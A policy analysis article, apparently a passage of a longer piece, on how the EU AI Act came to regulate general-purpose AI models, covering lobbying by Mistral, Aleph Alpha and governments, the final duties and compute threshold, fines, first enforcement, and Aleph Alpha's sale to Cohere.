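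Bareis accused the governments of shifting all compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms, public agencies and other users. The proposal would have shifted costs in that direction, but not all of them, since developers would still have had to produce the cards. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, also objected to freeing developers of all responsibility, although it did not want to overregulate them either. It said the G7 code should not replace important transparency requirements, which had to apply to foundation models too. DIHK speaks for businesses across the economy, so its position is evidence that German industry did not simply agree with Aleph Alpha.

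A tiered approach could also have protected small developers, by reserving the expensive duties for the largest models. According to The Decoder, the governments refused it because they feared that if a code bound only the major providers, mostly American, customers would trust smaller European ones less. That is a reasonable commercial worry, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about burdens, because if customers prefer providers that have to follow rules, the rules also benefit those providers.

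### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

In 2026 Mensch told the inquiry that regulation favours large companies more in technology than in other sectors, because only a solid company can absorb the extra cost. In June he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

Mistral repeated the charge, without naming anyone, in a statement to AFP on 15 September, the day OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced they were working on a body to oversee AI risks. The company said that some in the industry were promoting rules designed to favour themselves over their competitors (Estado de Minas, *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores*, 2026). Two weeks later Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, *'A cover for the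 negligence'*, 2026).

The lobbying of 2023 does not fit well with the view that binding rules on models would benefit incumbents. That October, Google (2023) asked the negotiators to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, and to have the Commission draw up a separate code of practice with industry and AI experts. The three governments proposed something similar a month later. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, led 15 associations in asking for rules on high-risk applications and not on "the underlying technology as such".

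That does not refute Mensch, who was speaking three years later about different companies and an American debate in which they might want different rules. A company can also oppose a law and still gain from it. He told the inquiry that companies respond to new rules by turning to lobbyists to get the most favourable application, and that the Americans win because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels. His own company competes with the ones he accuses and has as much to gain from the outcome. The motives on either side matter less than whether a rule imposes a fixed cost on everyone or one that rises with the power of the model.

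Mistral's September statement also conceded that models become "powerful actors" when they have some freedom to act and access to tools, but it blamed negligent deployment. It said safe use requires suitable infrastructure, oversight and strict separation of access rights. This applies the 2023 argument about uses to AI agents. But a customer deciding how much access to give an agent needs to know how the underlying model behaves, and much of that information has to come from the developer.

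### Europe's need for its own models

The three governments wanted European companies to "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". Mensch made the economic case in detail in 2026. Mistral was spending the equivalent of 10 percent of its payroll on AI, and he expected all of Europe to reach that level within three or four years, at a cost of about €1 trillion. He argued that if Europe bought the technology abroad, the money would finance research elsewhere. He also warned that foreign suppliers could cut off access, which would be especially dangerous for the armed forces.

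The trillion figure is a guess based on one AI company, which Mensch admitted was adopting the technology faster than others. His worry about dependence does not rely on that figure, and other European companies share his concern. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of DeepL, a German translation company, as saying "We need our own models", and Mensch as warning that Europe will get "leftovers" if it gives up on the most advanced AI.

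Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy (ANSA, *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act*, 2023). Some of the best evidence for her view came from the proposal's supporters. Le Maire had complained in Rome about Europe's low investment. O told the inquiry that money was the first problem for European sovereignty, and that it would remain a problem even in a perfectly favourable environment. He also thought Europe's fear of risk held innovation back, and he questioned whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the AI Act. But because he ranked money first, exempting models from the act would not have removed what he saw as the main obstacle.

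### Waiting for tested rules

The governments' remaining argument was that the rules were untested. This was a fair point in 2023, when the technical standards did not yet exist and nobody knew how to meet Parliament's duty on predictability.

O defended waiting with examples from history. If regulators had fixed the rules for aviation before inventors built aircraft and died in them, he said, there would have been no aircraft. He made the same argument about railway standards and about protection against radioactivity before Marie Curie's discoveries. But by November 2023 foundation models were well past the stage of invention. Companies were selling products built on them to the public, and the people at risk were no longer mainly the inventors. Curie is also an awkward example, because her work with radiation probably caused the illness that killed her.

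Waiting would also have taken a long time. After the observation period and the impact assessment, the EU would probably have needed new legislation to impose fines, and the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. On 15 November, three days before the non-paper, Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei mentioned a quicker option, which was to leave the details to a future AI council and to implementing acts, which the Commission can adopt without amending the act. He called delegation undesirable, but it would have let the EU adjust untested rules while keeping them binding.

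Bareis doubted that the codes would bind anyone in the meantime, and asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He overlooked the proposed governance body, which could have checked the cards, and the proposal to publicise suspected violations, which might have worried a company selling to banks or ministries. But publicity works only when somebody notices a breach, and a customer can spot a missing card much more easily than incorrect bias results.

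Other critics appealed directly to the governments. In an open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz on 26 November, Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, and a group of experts opposed leaving regulation to the companies (Euronews, 2023). Two days later, another group of AI experts wrote to the German government. In a passage quoted by Bareis, they warned that if the act dropped foundation models, its weakening or failure would be "a historic failure".

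By 30 November the Commission had proposed a compromise between the three governments' position and Parliament's. The German AI Association (2023), to which Aleph Alpha belonged, welcomed the efforts to find a solution.

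## The compromise in the final act and how it has worked

The last trilogue of the year opened on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. The negotiators agreed on the outline of the rules for models during the first night, well before they agreed on police use of facial recognition. They announced a deal on the whole act shortly before midnight on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks by Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

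Parliament dropped most of its demands on developers of ordinary models, and France, Germany and Italy accepted binding duties in two tiers, which their non-paper had rejected less than three weeks earlier. The result resembled the Spanish plan of early November. The act also kept codes, but to help providers show that they meet their legal duties, not to replace those duties as the non-paper had proposed.

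### How French resistance ended

Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal three days later in Toulouse. He warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and noted that Britain would have no such rules on foundation models.

France could still try to block the text, because the member states had to approve it by qualified majority. A blocking minority required at least four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent, so together they needed only one small ally. Without Germany, France and Italy have about 28 percent and would have needed several more allies.

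On 30 January 2024 the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support the act, and three days later the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it. France attached conditions about how the EU should apply the law, asking for room for competitive European models, protection for trade secrets and a limited burden on companies with high-risk systems. These were political requests and did not change the text. Parliament adopted the act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

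### What every provider must do

Article 53 sets four main duties for anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model, the act's term for roughly what the negotiators had called a foundation model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, including known or estimated energy consumption, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
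- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Only the summary has to be public, and the act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential. This partly addresses Arthur Mensch's complaint that the law might force Mistral to reveal business secrets. Under the Commission's July 2025 template for the summary, providers list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Small companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is less.

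Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute them and the developer publishes the model's parameters (weights). The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not apply to the most capable models, which the act classes as having systemic risk.

The licence condition excludes many models that companies describe as open. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that bans commercial use does not qualify. In 2024 Aleph Alpha released the weights and training code of its Pharia-1 models for "non-commercial open research and education". Mistral put a similar restriction on the weights of Mistral Large 2, its biggest model of that year.

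### The 10²⁵ line

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission can change this threshold, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's abilities, training data and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

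Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the training-compute threshold or learning that it will do so. The provider can argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission may later restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but the provider does not have to wait for permission to train or release it. Cédric O was therefore wrong when he told the French parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that, past a certain level of training compute, "vous devez solliciter une autorisation" (you must seek an authorisation), according to the Assemblée nationale record.

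O also told the inquiry that he would accept very strong duties for companies with enough users to be structurally important. The designation criteria partly reflect this, since a model can be placed in the upper tier because of its reach, but a little-used model can still qualify on compute alone.

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the six stands for roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Two models illustrate the calculation:

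| | Soofi S | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A German research consortium | Meta |
| Parameters used per token | about 3 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 27 trillion | about 15.6 trillion |
| Estimated training compute | 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Position | about a twentieth of the threshold | nearly four times the threshold |

The figures for Soofi S come from Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi S 30B-A3B*. The model has 30 billion parameters but activates only about a tenth of them for each token, so the calculation counts only the active ones. Even if all 30 billion were counted, the model would reach only about half the threshold. It would still normally count as a general-purpose model, because it exceeds the indicative minimum of 10²³ FLOP that the Commission's guidelines set for models that generate language.

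O's complaint that compute-based rules hurt small companies has some force for well-funded newcomers, but very little for the small firms he described. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip when the act passed, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, which at $2 to $3 an hour would cost roughly $14 million to $21 million. A ten-person firm adapting someone else's model will not get near that threshold by accident. A start-up like Mistral, whose first funding round would have covered that cost several times over, could cross it within a year or two.

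### Extra duties, the code and the fines

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties are broad, and the code of practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, which published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists four dangers for providers to examine in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation;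 and loss of human control over the model. It also sets deadlines for a first incident report, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. A provider that refuses must show by other adequate means that it complies with the act. Mistral, Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

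Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine is proportionally heaviest for the smallest companies. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and its maximum fine on that turnover would be €30 million. The Commission could in theory fine a start-up with €5 million in revenue three times that amount, although it has to keep fines proportionate.

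### Demands and outcome

Mistral and Aleph Alpha had wanted the act to regulate only applications. In a November 2023 statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Mensch called foundation models an engine and wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He compared them to the programming language C, which nobody regulates just because it can be used to write malware. The final act does regulate foundation models themselves, though much more lightly than Parliament had proposed.

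| Issue | Parliament | Three governments | Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on models | Binding, for all | Codes requiring model cards | None | Binding, for all |
| Stricter upper tier | No | No | No | Yes, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | All models | Not required | No duty | Only models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Data governance for all; copyright summary for generative models | No specific duty | No duty; Mensch wanted trade secrets protected | Copyright policy and public summary for all |
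| Energy | Reduce and measure use | No specific duty | No duty | Document consumption, with an open-source exemption |
| Central record | All models in an EU database | Published model cards | No duty | Notification above the threshold |
| Sanctions | Yes | None at first | None for models | Fines by the Commission from August 2026 |

The companies soon said they were satisfied. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final version was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said "the current version of the AI Act is fine", crediting last-minute improvements. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes both men as evidence that their lobbying worked. It argues that the deal deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations and left "only a set of transparency rules" for ordinary models.

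That is largely right for models below the threshold, whose developers no longer have to reduce risks to health or fundamental rights, examine datasets for bias or design for adequate performance. A hospital that builds on such a model can expect information about its limits, but Article 53 does not oblige the developer to look for the flaws that matter most to patients.

Checks on fundamental rights, which the campaigners gave as an example of a deleted duty, partly became the responsibility of deployers. Article 27 requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, such as public bodies, to assess the effect on people's rights. The three governments had wanted to shift responsibility in this direction. The deployers also got extra time to prepare, as their duty applies only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

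"Transparency rules" is an incomplete description, because every provider also needs a copyright policy, including those with open-source models. The upper tier was small but already growing in March 2024. The campaigners maintained that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra had used several times 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Mistral on both sides of the line

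Mistral probably entered that tier within months. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Mistral did not publish the number of training tokens, so Epoch AI inferred the figure from clues such as likely hardware and test scores. The model has 123 billion parameters, so by the usual formula it would have crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about 13.6 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1. The estimate is therefore plausible, but less reliable than a declaration by the company would be.

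It is harder to tell whether Mistral's newest large model exceeds the compute threshold. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 4, launched on 6 October 2026, has a trillion parameters. If the model used all of them for every token, it would cross the threshold after training on less than 2 trillion tokens. If it used only 50 billion per token, it would need more than 33 trillion. The total parameter count therefore doesn't settle the question, and neither does Mistral's signature under the code's safety chapter, since several small companies with no models above the threshold also signed the whole code.

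Mistral's attitude to the rules remained mixed. On 3 July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking the Commission to postpone key parts of the act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models due to apply on 2 August. The Commission refused, and a week later Mistral said it would sign the code. A company can reasonably ask for a delay while preparing for the original date, but Mistral's quick decision to sign suggests that it did not find the duties unworkable.

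The act did not deter investors either. Mistral was worth €5.8 billion in 2024, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive*. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion. This growth counts against O's warning that the act could kill the company. But he was warning about a stricter version than the one that passed, and for most of this period the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on models.

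### The omnibus and the first enforcement

Companies got the delay they had asked for through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses but left the main duties on models and their enforcement date in place. It also added a ban, effective from December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page. The EU therefore delayed many of the rules on applications that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had said they preferred, while the rules on models that they had opposed took effect on schedule.

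The model duties took effect in August 2025, with a further two years for models already on the market. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict access to the market. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request.

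The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative during the preceding year, but the office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

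The first large test concerns two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. After they disclosed safety incidents involving their models, the Commission asked how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The companies may contest the Commission's authority, because Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the incidents happened during tests.

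In November a group of organisations and researchers, including The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to verify claims about compute and test results. For example, outsiders can only estimate the training compute of Mistral Large 2, so without access to Mistral's records they cannot tell whether the company had to notify the Commission.

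### Aleph Alpha's retreat and sale

Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models before the rules on them applied. In September 2024 Andrulis said having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business. Mukherjee and Pasquini of Reuters wrote in April 2026 that the company had abandoned large models like those behind ChatGPT to concentrate on specialised applications. It continued to develop models, however. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as a developer of small language models for companies and government agencies, and dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that it announced a new one, Kolibri, that autumn.

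A shortage of money is a more likely reason for the retreat than the AI Act, whose final version Andrulis had called fine. Deutscher puts the company's total venture funding at about $126 million, far below the $500 million it announced in November 2023. Much of that sum was research funding and business commitments, not cash for shares.

He later had to step down as chief executive. A few months later, in April 2026, the Canadian company Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. The companies call the deal a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger of the two, was the buyer. The combined company is to keep Cohere's name, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg.

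The two signed the final agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval, and expected to complete it by the end of the year. Until then Aleph Alpha belongs to its existing shareholders, who include the Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl. Schwarz has promised €500 million for the combined company.
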